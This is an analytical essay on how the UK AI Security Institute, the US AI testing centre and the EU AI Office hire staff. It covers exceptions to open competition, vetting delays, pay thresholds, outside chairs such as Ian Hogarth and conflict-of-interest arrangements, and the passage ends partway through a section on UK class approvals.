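# Hiring powers, secondments and pay rules in the staffing of government AI testing bodies

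## How governments normally hire, and where the time goes

Government AI testing bodies examine advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and security flaws, sometimes before release. They need people who know how to build and break such models. Most of those people work for AI companies, which can hire in about a week. Government hiring follows rules meant to be fair and hard to abuse, and usually takes months. Between 2023 and 2026, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each set up a body to test or oversee advanced models, and each had to find lawful ways around parts of its own hiring system.

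### The three bodies

The UK institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute in November, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI's *Careers* page describes it as a research institution within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but that may be changing. The Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and the AI minister's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), appeared under the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November, AISI's website still listed DSIT as its parent department, below a letter from the institute's two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*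 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

The Biden administration announced the US centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. In June 2025 the commerce secretary announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (Burkhardt 2025, *NIST Announcements*). The centre changed its name again in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials out of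 Commerce.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which created it by a decision in January 2024 and placed it in DG CONNECT, the directorate-general for digital policy. The office oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, so unlike the other two bodies, it has legal powers over the companies whose models it examines.

### The default rules

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires British government departments to fill civil service posts on merit, after fair and open competition. This means they must advertise the post so that people outside government can apply, assess every candidate in the same way, and appoint the best one available. The Civil Service Commission (2025), an independent regulator, publishes principles for interpreting the Act and audits departments against them.

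The rule also limits patronage. Ministers may meet shortlisted candidates, but only with someone from the Commission present. A minister who dislikes the panel's choice can ask it to reconsider, but if the panel changes its ranking, the Commission's board must approve the resulting appointment. Special advisers, who are ministers' political appointees, may not take part. In 2024-25 departments hired 56,194 people by open competition and 4,498 (about 7% of the total) by exception, which means lawfully but without a competition.

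An open competition may still appoint an existing civil servant. Civil Service Commissioners chaired 166 senior competitions that year, and 74% of the people appointed were already civil servants, though some of these posts may have been advertised only inside the service. The assessment method has also favoured people who know the system. Since 2018 the service has scored applicants on "success profiles", which cover behaviours and strengths as well as ability, experience and technical skill. According to Markson (2026), in *Civil service recruitment*, the government now intends to replace them with a model that stresses skills and expertise. The UK institute had already relaxed its interviews as far as it could, following civil service requirements but not demanding answers in the service's usual rigid formats.

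The US government hires by default through the competitive service, which had about 1.2 million employees in September 2024. It began with the Pendleton Act of 1883, which Congress passed to end the "spoils system" of giving federal jobs to political supporters and personal contacts. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) sets out the steps. An agency analyses the job and posts it on the USAJOBS website. It then checks who is eligible, rates and ranks those who qualify, and gives a manager the top group to choose from. Military veterans get preference in the ranking, and applicants must usually be US citizens.

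This process often does little to test applicants' skills. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), 90% of competitive announcements open to the public relied solely on a self-assessment questionnaire and a résumé review by personnel staff. An applicant could rate their own skill at training neural networks as five out of five, and the person reviewing their résumé might never have trained one. The government's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 ended the use of self-ratings to rank candidates and required at least one technical or alternative assessment in every competitive hire. It also added four essay questions to most professional job announcements. One asks how the applicant would help advance the President's executive orders and policy priorities, even though the hiring system is designed to keep political loyalty out.

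The EU reserves most of its permanent posts for people who pass an open competition, usually run by the European Personnel Selection Office for several institutions at once. Successful candidates go onto a reserve list from which departments fill vacancies, so passing does not guarantee a job. The EU's Staff Regulations call for recruits of high ability and integrity, drawn from as wide a geographical spread of member states as possible. The geographical aim, which has no real British or American counterpart, guards against patronage in which a few national governments fill the institutions with their own people. A competition commonly takes many months, and successful candidates can then wait even longer for a suitable post.

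### Where the days go

The British and American averages do not measure the same thing. The UK figure runs from the publication of the advert to the end of basic pre-employment checks, so it excludes security vetting and everything before the advert. The National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023) found an average of 100 calendar days across the main departments, ranging from 84 to 122. Gould (2024), in *Civil Servants*, reported much shorter times, with departmental medians of 25 to 69 days for campaigns that finished between April and June 2024, and 20 to 70 days for the two lowest senior grades. Some of the apparent fall may be real, but a median does not reflect how long the slowest cases take, and Gould's answer does not define where the count starts and stops, so 100 days is the more cautious figure for planning.

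The US figure covers more of the process, from a manager's request to the new employee's first day. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, gives an official baseline of 101 days for the 2024 financial year and a target of 80 in its *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*. OPM's chief information officer has since given an average of 87 days, which Starr, in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, still calls "whopping".

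OPM's *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap*, an older planning document, divides the 80 days into 54 from the first check of the need to an accepted tentative offer and 26 from then to the start date. The Federation of American Scientists divides the actual average of 101 days into 55 before acceptance and 46 after it. If both documents mean the same acceptance, nearly all of the overrun came after the candidate had accepted, so faster contests would not have fixed it.

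First, someone has to approve the post. The US plan allows two days for this, one to check the need and one to approve the request, but that assumes there is no hiring freeze. President Trump froze hiring on 20 January 2025 and extended the freeze twice, to 15 October, with exemptions for national security and some other fields. An order that October required each agency to set up a committee to approve the filling of every vacancy, and to draw up annual staffing plans. OPM's later guidance on those plans stresses technology hiring, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Pushes Agencies to Prioritize Tech Hiring in New Workforce Planning Guidance*.

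Next, officials grade the job by writing down what it involves and deciding its rank, which largely fixes its pay. They then advertise it, choose a candidate, seek approval for the salary if it departs from the normal scale, and wait for the candidate to be vetted and to work out their notice with their present employer.

The table shows how long a research engineer would spend in each stage, assuming that the job requires a clearance before the first day and that the engineer will not resign from their current job until it arrives. The UK figures are based on the National Audit Office's averages and an assumed notice period of 60 days. The US figures are based on OPM's plan, but with recent clearance times in place of the ten days it allows for starting an investigation. Those times come from the government's vetting agency, as reported by the trade site ClearanceJobs in *How Long Does It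 Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

| Stage | UK, days | US, days | Can a power to appoint shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for the post | outside the official count | 2 | No |
| Job description and grading | outside the official count | 6 | Hardly |
| Advertising | within the 100 below | 12 | UK yes, US a little |
| Selection and basic checks | 100, including advertising | 31 | UK mostly, US by up to 16 |
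| Offer and pay approval | outside the official count | 5 | No |
| Security vetting | 59 (mid-level) or 171 (highest) | 156 (Secret) or 227 (Top Secret) | No |
| Notice and start | 60 (assumed) | 14 | No |
| Total | 219 or 331 | 226 or 297 | |

These totals are rough. The averages come from different years and populations, the American clearance times cover the fastest 90% of cases for contractors' staff, and some stages can overlap. The UK totals are also too low, since three of the stages have no official figure. An exception in the UK removes the need for a contest, but it cannot save the whole 100 days. Even if it did, the engineer would start after 119 days with the mid-level clearance and after 231 with the highest.

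The American saving is smaller. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip rating, ranking and veterans' preference. In OPM's plan, evaluating applications and issuing the ranked list take 16 days together, which is about the most the authority can save. That is a fifth of an 80-day hire without a clearance and about 5% of the Top Secret case. The manager's 15 days of interviews and reference checks remain, and a testing body would want to keep them. The UK institute asks candidates for its technical jobs to do one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, and it would probably be hard to choose a good research engineer with much less.

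Using a special hiring power can also add a stage. Some British exceptions to the normal hiring rules first need approval from the regulator, the Civil Service Commission. In August 2026 it began publishing monthly data on how long it takes to handle these requests (Civil Service Commission, 2026).

### Vetting and residency

Special hiring powers don't remove the need for vetting, because a different organisation does it for a different reason. A competition is meant to find the best candidate, while vetting checks whether the state can trust that candidate with secrets, which matters just as much when the appointment was quick. In Britain, vetting is done by United Kingdom Security Vetting, a unit of the Cabinet Office. The three main levels are the Counter Terrorist Check, the Security Check and Developed Vetting, which is the most intrusive. The National Audit Office's *Investigation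 into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) put the unit's average yearly load at 164,700 cases for the first two levels and 17,900 for the third. A testing body exempt from open competition still sends its recruits to the same unit as everyone else.

How long they wait today is hard to establish, because the 59 and 171 days in the table come from only five departments. The other eleven could not supply accurate figures. There are signs of improvement. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024) says the vetting unit aims to complete 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days, though the regulator allows itself up to 95 more for its own part of the process. The Home Office's *How long will it take to process my security clearance application* tells recruits that 75% of clearances take no more than 38 days.

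Ministers have been less specific. Anderson (2025), in *Civil Service*, told Parliament that vetting performance was at an "all time high". When an MP asked for the average time at each level, Jarvis (2025), in *Vetting*, replied that the unit was meeting its targets. Sandher-Jones (2026), in *Defence*, also said the unit was meeting its targets, and added that no standard timeframe fits all cases. If Developed Vetting now takes 95 days, the longer British case in the table falls from 331 days to 255. Vetting and notice would still account for most of that time.

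Residency rules are harder to get around than any queue. According to the UK institute, the two lower clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting usually requires ten or more. An engineer who moved from Montreal to London in January 2026 could therefore expect to qualify for a Security Check in 2028 and for Developed Vetting in 2036. No appointing power changes those dates. The institute can hire almost any nationality into technical roles and sponsor their visas, and not every role needs vetting, so such an engineer could still work there. The effect is to divide the research staff into people who may see the most sensitive material and people who may not, by a test that has nothing to do with skill. (Non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules as well.)

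In the United States the usual obstacle is citizenship, which most federal jobs require whether or not they involve secrets. Some of the centre's staff may not need a full clearance because they work on unclassified evaluations, but those who work with the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies presumably do.

Choosing people who already have security clearance saves time. The Home Office tells recruits that it may be able to transfer a clearance from a previous employer. This favours staff on loan from elsewhere in government over outsiders, however quickly the outsiders can be appointed.

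### Appointing, paying and keeping

"Hiring flexibility" covers at least three things, and a body can have one without the others, though people in this debate often speak of it as a single thing.

The power to appoint is legal permission to put a particular person in a post without some of the usual steps. British exceptions and American direct-hire authority are examples. The power to pay is permission to offer more than the grade allows. A body needs both, because a candidate may turn down a quick offer that pays too little or take another job before a generous offer arrives. The power to keep is the ability to offer someone a lasting post on terms good enough to make them stay. Bodies often lack this power, since many of the quickest ways to appoint people are quick because the appointments are temporary. A body may also have a power and not use it. In the 2024 financial year, 26% of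 American hiring managers did not know what hiring flexibilities were available to them, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Fast hiring can also harm a testing body after the recruit arrives. Capture cost is the loss of independent judgement that follows when staff or leaders depend on an interest the body should assess. The obvious case is a researcher on loan from an AI company who expects to return there. The term covers only dependence that runs through people. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill for access. This legal weakness would remain even if every employee were a career official, but it makes capture through staff more dangerous, because a body that needs a company's cooperation already has a reason to go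 easy on it.

Ordinary hiring does not prevent the loss of skill, institutional memory or output when people leave, or can be removed, soon after they arrive. The Federation of American Scientists counted 33,802 federal civil servants who quit in the 2023 financial year with less than a year of service. A successor can usually pick up the work in a large department, but in a small testing team the person who leaves may be the only one who knows how an evaluation was built. If the job needs a clearance, replacing them takes another 200 or 300 days.

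## Leaders brought in from outside

A minister who wants a new body running within weeks can start by choosing its leader without a competition. In Britain, the minister may appoint an external chair, someone from outside the civil service who leads a public body for a fixed period, often part-time and sometimes unpaid. The chair sets direction, recruits people and speaks for the body in public, while civil servants manage the staff and are accountable for the body's spending. The 2010 Act's rule on fair and open competition does not apply because the chair does not join the civil service.

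People easily confuse the role with several others.

| Role | Who appoints | What the person can do | How the job ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| External chair | A minister | Sets strategy and recruits, but cannot commit public money | The term runs out or the minister ends it |
| Director | The civil service | Manages staff and a delegated budget | Usually stays when ministers change |
| Minister | The Prime Minister | Decides policy and answers to Parliament | Leaves with the government, or earlier |
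| Special adviser | A minister, with the Prime Minister's approval | Gives political advice, but cannot approve spending or manage permanent officials | Leaves with the minister |
| US special government employee | A federal agency | Any temporary duties the agency assigns, for up to 130 days in a year | The period runs out or the agency ends it |

In the United States, "special government employee" is an employment status, so a person who holds it might advise a committee or run a programme. Special government employees can usually keep an outside job, and some federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to them less strictly than to regular staff. In that respect they resemble an external chair, who is not a government employee.

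### Ian Hogarth's position

The UK institute's first leader was Ian Hogarth, who had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The UK government's press release of 18 June 2023, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said he would report directly to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary. The Taskforce would work with the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines.

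The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) describes a more ordinary arrangement. The permanent secretary, the official who runs the department, was the Taskforce's accounting officer and so answered personally to Parliament for its spending. The department's ministers were accountable to Parliament for the Taskforce, and the Treasury's usual controls applied. Neither document names a decision that Hogarth could take alone. His authority was mostly informal and came from officials knowing that he could ask the Prime Minister for help.

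Hogarth also had less time for the job than a director would. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) records that he told a House of Lords committee that September that he was doing it unpaid and on top of his day job. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists three consecutive terms, the first of 18 months and the last ending in December 2025. The department classed him as a "ministerial direct appointee", which means the secretary of state could simply pick him.

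### The staffing record

When Hogarth arrived, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce counted more than 50 years of collective experience in its research team, which included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety non-profits. The total had reached 150 years by 30 October, according to the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Hogarth had chosen this total as the measure of the Taskforce's progress.

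The figure for combined experience flatters the Taskforce. Five days after the first report came out, Hogarth told the Lords committee that the Taskforce had ten people with real frontier expertise, which implies an average of about five years each. One professor with 15 years in the field adds as much to the total as five people like Rajkumar, although five engineers can probably build more tests. The figure also ignores working hours. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford, and two other recruits came on loan from a non-profit they had founded. Neither report explains how it counted people like these. The total also grows by one year per person each year, even if the team hires nobody.

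Later headcounts make the 150 years harder to interpret. AISI announced in its *Third progress report* that 23 new researchers had started since October, and in May 2024 it put the team at "over 30 technical researchers" (AISI, 2024). If few people left in between, the team at the end of October can't have been much larger than the ten it had in September, yet AISI wrote in the second report that its research capacity had tripled. Perhaps the October figure included part-timers and advisers whom the later counts left out, or people who had accepted a job but were still working out their notice, which would be normal for a team hiring quickly. In either case, some of the 150 years would have belonged to people who were not working full-time at the institute.

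The growth was real all the same. A department with one specialist in June 2023 had more than 30 the following May.

### What the Vaccine Taskforce's chair did

The Vaccine Taskforce is the best-documented case of an outside leader, partly because a public inquiry later questioned the people involved. In May 2020 the health secretary, at Prime Minister Boris Johnson's request, asked the biotech investor Kate Bingham to become its full-time chair. In her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Bingham recalls accepting on condition that she had a clear mandate, a direct line to the Prime Minister, a dedicated budget, a six-month term and the right to approve all communications. The taskforce was also to sit in the business department "with rapid decision-making", according to a second copy of the statement (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025).

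As far as Bingham knew, there was no open selection for the role, which the statement describes as a "temporary unpaid advisory position". She had been at university with Johnson, and a cousin of her mother had married into his family. She described the relationship as not very close, but ordinary hiring rules are meant to prevent doubts about whether such connections influenced an appointment.

The Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, chose Nick Elliott as director general. Bingham, the chair, recruited the industry experts, while Elliott built the team that dealt with Whitehall and made sure that everything was lawful. By the time Bingham left, more than 150 people worked across the taskforce. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023), the director general was formally responsible for the programme throughout, and a panel of ministers from the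 health and business departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office took every key spending decision. Bingham shaped the deals, but she could not approve them. The taskforce was fast because the people who could approve them all sat on one panel.

Bingham reported to the Prime Minister but had little contact with him, and spoke to the business secretary most weekends instead. Yet in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 4 Public Hearing on 21 January 2025* (2025), she strongly defended reporting directly to him. The health and business departments were at odds, and she expected ministers and officials to interfere with anyone who lacked the Prime Minister's authority. She seems to have benefited from the direct line mostly without having to use it.

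It is less clear how much of the result she caused. The government's review credits the mix of outside and civil service expertise, close work with suppliers, quick approvals and attention from the top. It also notes the government's willingness to pay for vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and the large commercial rewards for companies that succeeded. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, which accompanied the inquiry's vaccines report in April 2026, also treats the taskforce as one cause among several, alongside earlier research and existing infrastructure. An earlier official review, from December 2020, put more weight on the members' expertise, but its author, Sir Richard Sykes, later chaired the taskforce.

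The dates of the vaccine deals give a little evidence of Bingham's effect. She is very unlikely to have been the main reason for the AstraZeneca deal, which the review dates to 17 May 2020, eleven days after she accepted the job. AstraZeneca and Oxford University had already announced their own agreement in April. She is more likely to have been the main reason for the Pfizer deal of 20 July, although the United States signed its own Pfizer deal two days later under different leaders. The six other deals in the portfolio all came after her arrival, and choosing them required people who could judge some 200 vaccine candidates. When Bingham started, the department had already given the job of surveying the candidates to a management consultancy with no specialist knowledge of vaccines. She had her own experts do it instead, which is probably the clearest case of an outsider changing what the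 government did.

Clive Dix, Bingham's deputy, became the taskforce's second chair, unpaid, in December 2020 at the request of the chief scientific adviser and a minister. According to his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), he never received a satisfactory letter of appointment, and he resigned in April 2021. The 2023 review names Bingham and then Sykes as chairs but omits Dix.

Hogarth's Taskforce copied the Vaccine Taskforce in having an unpaid leader from outside government, a direct line to the Prime Minister and, a little later, a partnership with a senior official. But the Vaccine Taskforce had a £5.2 billion programme and a purchase to complete, after which Bingham could leave. The AI Taskforce had £100 million, which it spent at first mainly on recruiting researchers, and it had to keep testing new models for as long as companies released them. In a paper published by the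 UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the Vaccine Taskforce's own leaders warned that their pace would be "difficult to replicate in peacetime" and proposed a permanent agency to take over.

### How much did Hogarth cause?

Much of what the AI Taskforce had in the summer of 2023 came from people other than its chair, Ian Hogarth. The government committed the £100 million in April, two months before he started. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, had recruited Rajkumar. By the time the government announced Hogarth's appointment, AI companies had promised early access to their models and Sunak was planning the AI Safety Summit, which took place on 1 and 2 November. Sunak also released Ollie Ilott, who ran the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office, to become the Taskforce's director. Hogarth's report describes Ilott as well known in government for recruiting and shaping teams.

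The researchers had reasons beyond money for coming. Hogarth told the Lords committee that companies were offering them ten times as much to stay in the private sector, and the second progress report acknowledges that the Taskforce could not compete on pay. But the Taskforce's funding made the jobs possible and meant researchers could expect a team to join and computers to use.

The summit better explains the speed. It gave officials a reason to hurry and recruits a reason to join that autumn rather than the next year. It cannot explain all of the growth, because the team kept expanding into 2024, though some people who started after the summit had probably accepted their offers before it.

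The Prime Minister's sponsorship is the hardest factor to separate from Hogarth's own effect, since it was also the source of his influence. Sunak lost the general election in July 2024, but the new Labour government reappointed Hogarth that December and again in February 2025. This is the best evidence that, by then at least, his position did not depend on Sunak's support.

An outsider's contacts should matter most in persuading leading researchers to join the government, which Hogarth called the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced. He also described AI researchers urging their own contacts to apply. A career official would have struggled to reach these people or to judge which of them were good. But most of this evidence comes from Hogarth's own progress reports, which he compared to the updates a start-up sends its investors, and readers don't expect such updates to give a balanced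 account of the founder's contribution.

Staffing before and after Hogarth became chair gives a rough measure of his effect. Between April and mid-June 2023 the department had money and political interest but no chair, and it still had only one frontier researcher when he arrived. Eleven weeks later it had ten. This is weak evidence that Hogarth made the difference, because an ordinary British appointment takes longer than the ten weeks before he arrived, and Ilott wasn't there in the spring either. The chair probably had a large effect on who wanted to come but a much smaller one on how fast the state could employ them, since he had no power to waive hiring rules.

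### What he owned, and what he sold

People with useful contacts in an industry often have money invested in it too. When Hogarth took the job, he held stakes in two AI developers, Anthropic and Stability AI, and in two companies working on AI safety and security, Conjecture and Lakera. The department judged all four to fall directly within the Taskforce's scope. He and the permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, reviewed his investments and agreed what to do about each.

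Hogarth sold his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera under an agreement that fixed the price as of June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from later changes in their value. This is stricter than an ordinary promise to sell, under which the owner still gains if the price rises before the sale. He kept his holding in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from it. He had to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and could not pass confidential information to his outside businesses.

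He stayed at Plural throughout, but agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and to give up any direct economic interest in them, except for small passive holdings through a collective fund. Bingham's restrictions were tighter. She left several boards, and her firm stopped its funds from trading in vaccine companies during her term and for a year afterwards, even though one fund was a listed trust that needed such shares to track its market. An equivalent rule would have kept Plural out of much of the AI industry for about three and a half years, and it's hard to see an active AI investor accepting that for an unpaid job.

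How well the agreement works depends on who decides what is "in scope". Hogarth also sold a stake in Faculty, an AI company that the department considered outside the Taskforce's scope. By October 2023 the Taskforce was listing Faculty as a partner. The classification did no harm because Hogarth had sold his stake, but a chair who did only what the agreement required could have kept the shares.

At the Lords hearing in September 2023, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, urged the department to publish the steps it had taken, to protect Hogarth as much as the public. Hogarth welcomed the idea but wanted to wait until the sales were complete. (Stability AI's head of public policy, who was also giving evidence, said the company particularly welcomed Hogarth's appointment.) The department first published the list in October 2024, 13 months after the hearing and 16 months into Hogarth's job,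 so outsiders could not check the arrangement for most of his first term.

A conflict of interest can also arise long after the initial checks on an appointee. Matt Clifford was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and chaired ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. In 2026 he took an international role at Anthropic and planned to keep the ARIA post. The chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest", and about a week later Clifford announced he would step down. According to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, he agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while the government looked for a replacement. Appointees can value and sell their shares on the first day, but nobody can deal in advance with a job offer that arrives years later. Whether such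 ties affect people's judgement is a separate question.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the US centre, but he left within days. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, cited a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a legal fight with the administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

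The department gave a milder account, which Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Officials had picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded, and thanked him for his willingness to serve. The two accounts differ on whether he had properly started and why he left. In both, the department chose him and then replaced him almost at once.

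Hogarth had owned part of the same company, a financial tie that an official could remove by arranging a sale. The reported objection to Burns was that he had worked for a company the White House was fighting, and his past employment could not be undone. A recusal might have satisfied someone worried about bias towards Anthropic, but it would have done little for someone who didn't want people from Anthropic working at the centre. The two men also had different jobs. Burns was to be the director, in charge of the centre's staff and daily work. In London, a civil servant from the Prime Minister's office held that post, and Hogarth worked alongside him.

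Chris Fall, the replacement, looked much safer politically. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and had since spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned after three months. According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, a Commerce official told reporters that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. But when the department introduced him in April as the centre's next director, it did not mention a short stay. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, also took over as the centre's acting head, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks.

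*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, described the centre as still without a permanent leader on 8 November. By then some staff were reporting informally to the White House. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, so it also had less to offer candidates for the post.

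### Who protects a leader without a sponsor?

Nothing in the record suggests that ability saved anyone's job. Bingham had the Prime Minister's backing, and Hogarth had it when he most needed it. Someone at Commerce evidently wanted Burns, but nobody was willing or able to defend the choice to the White House. Sponsors may matter less than these cases suggest, since Fall had served the same president before and still left quickly.

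A clear letter of appointment helps. Bingham agreed her mandate and term before she began, and Hogarth's terms had published end dates. Dix had no satisfactory letter and left after about four months. Such a letter makes an early dismissal by a minister visible and gives the chair something to cite in a dispute, though it would not necessarily prevent the dismissal.

Splitting the leadership protects the body more than its leader. When Bingham left, the director general and the civil servants still knew how the programme worked. The American centre relied on one leader, and losing its leader twice in four months left the job to a NIST director who also had a whole agency to run.

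In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would give the centre a statutory basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would protect the director only if it also set a term or limited the reasons for dismissal. Making the director hard to remove also carries a risk, since direct appointment is tolerable partly because it is brief. If a minister could choose a friend without a contest and that friend then had ten years of secure tenure, the result would be the patronage that the merit rules were written to stop.

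Outside leaders who are meant to stay should therefore be chosen by competition, which need not take long. The British government's Sovereign AI unit said in August 2026 that it had chosen Suzanne Ashman as managing partner through a five-stage, three-month process with more than 60 candidates (Sovereign AI, 2026). It said outside experts helped with the interviews and ministers were not involved. Ashman joined as a civil servant, and recuses herself where her own or her family's finances might conflict with the work. If Commerce had started a competition of that length when Fall resigned, it would probably have had a permanent director by November.

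## UK exceptions to open competition and the institute's class approvals

A three-month competition may suit the hiring of a managing partner, but AI companies normally hire researchers in about a week, from application to first day. The UK institute also could not use Hogarth's route for its researchers, because they join the civil service. The 2010 Act already gave the institute a lawful way to employ people without a full competition.

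### The ten exceptions

Section 10 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, in *Part 1 The civil service*, lists the selections to which the rule on fair and open competition does not apply. They include the selection of heads of diplomatic missions, special advisers, and anyone exempt under the Civil Service Commission's recruitment principles. Under section 12, the Commission can exempt people only if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the service needs the exemption to take part in a government employment initiative.

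Section 12 also lets the Commission write an exception for either particular appointments or "descriptions of appointments", and give other authorities discretion over its use. This is probably the legal basis for the approval the institute later obtained, which covered a type of job before anyone knew who would fill it.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten exceptions to open competition. Six have little bearing on AI testing: employment schemes for people such as ex-offenders, the return of former civil servants, exchanges with Northern Ireland's civil service, transfers of staff from other public bodies, and two kinds of transfer for whole organisations. Of the other four, three let departments bring in outsiders, and Exception 10 lets them make some temporary staff permanent, which matters once a fixed term runs out.

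Under the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018), departments may use Exception 1 to make temporary appointments of up to two years when the need is too urgent, or the job too short, for a full competition to be practicable or proportionate. The exception depends on the job, so the person appointed need not have rare skills. Departments also use it for summer interns and driving examiners, according to the Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024).

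Exception 3 covers secondments, in which the worker stays employed by the home organisation. The review gives the example of a systems engineer who knew how to run untrusted code safely. No existing employee could do the job, and the department could not match industry salaries, so it filled the role through a secondment.

Exception 4 depends on the person having highly specialist skills. Civil Service World's *Departments to get new freedoms on ‘highly specialist’ appointments* quotes the draft, which allowed appointments of up to two years for skills "not readily available within the civil service". AI researchers seem an obvious fit, but departments rarely use the exception. Of the 461 requests that the Civil Service Commission considered in 2024-25, five relied on Exception 4, against 227 for secondments and 180 for temporary appointments. Perhaps departments find it easier to show that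 a job is urgent than to show that none of several hundred thousand civil servants could do it.

### Who approves what

Departments can approve most exceptions themselves, and the Commission audits a sample afterwards. Some cases need the Commission's agreement in advance.

| Appointment by exception | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Grade and salary both below Pay Band 2, for up to two years | The department |
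| Grade of Pay Band 2 or above | The Commission |
| Any grade, with a salary at or above the Pay Band 2 minimum | The Commission |
| Someone who already had an exception in the past 12 months | The Commission, except for returning former civil servants |
| Fixed term of more than two years in total | The Commission |
| Change or extension to a Pay Band 2 appointment that the Commission approved earlier | The Commission |

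The 12-month rule stops a department from giving one person several short exceptions in a row without anyone outside noticing. The salary test works pro rata, so a professor paid £44,000 for two days a week would count as earning £110,000.

The Commission refused only eight of the 461 requests in 2024-25, approving 421 as submitted and 32 in part. It refused none of the 126 requests for a new appointment at or above the Pay Band 2 threshold, though it cut back 12 of them. The low refusal rate could mean that the test is weak, or that departments ask for advice first and drop their worst cases, which the Commission encourages them to do. The published totals don't show which explanation is right, because they leave out requests that departments never made.

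### Why an engineer can need a director's approval

Pay Band 2 is the director grade, and a director might run a division of a few hundred people. A research engineer at the institute who manages nobody may still need the same approval as a director because of their salary.

Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, put the Pay Band 2 minimum at £97,000 in 2024 in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*. A copy of AISI's *Research Scientist* job advert offers £105,000 to £115,000 at one level and £125,000 to £135,000 at the next. Those packages include civil service base salaries of £55,805 and £68,770, and a technical allowance makes up the rest. On base pay alone, both jobs would fall well below the threshold, so the department could approve an exception itself. The Commission evidently counts the whole package, since it lists institute engineers as Pay Band 2 cases.

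This is common outside AI too. The Civil Service Commission (2024) reported that in 2023-24 the chief executive approved 39 exceptions for jobs at Pay Band 2 and 75 for lower-graded jobs whose pay reached that level. Departments often overlook the rule. The Treasury, the energy regulator Ofgem and the National Crime Agency committed serious breaches that year by paying someone above the threshold without first getting approval.

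The rule is presumably meant to stop a department from giving a favoured outsider a modest title and a director's salary without any outside check. The threshold was £87,000 when Civil Service World published *Civil service recruitment rules eased to help plug Brexit skills gaps*. It has since risen much more slowly than AI salaries, so a safeguard intended for a few senior people now applies to ordinary technical staff.

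The salary test applies only to exceptions. If the institute hired the same engineer through an open competition, the Commission would not normally take part, because whether a Commissioner chairs a competition depends on the post's grade, not its salary.

### How the class approvals work

A body that needed twenty such engineers would have to send the Commission twenty business cases and wait for a decision on each, and candidates might accept other jobs in the meantime. A class approval avoids this by letting a department make a set number of appointments without open competition and without going back to the Commission for each one.

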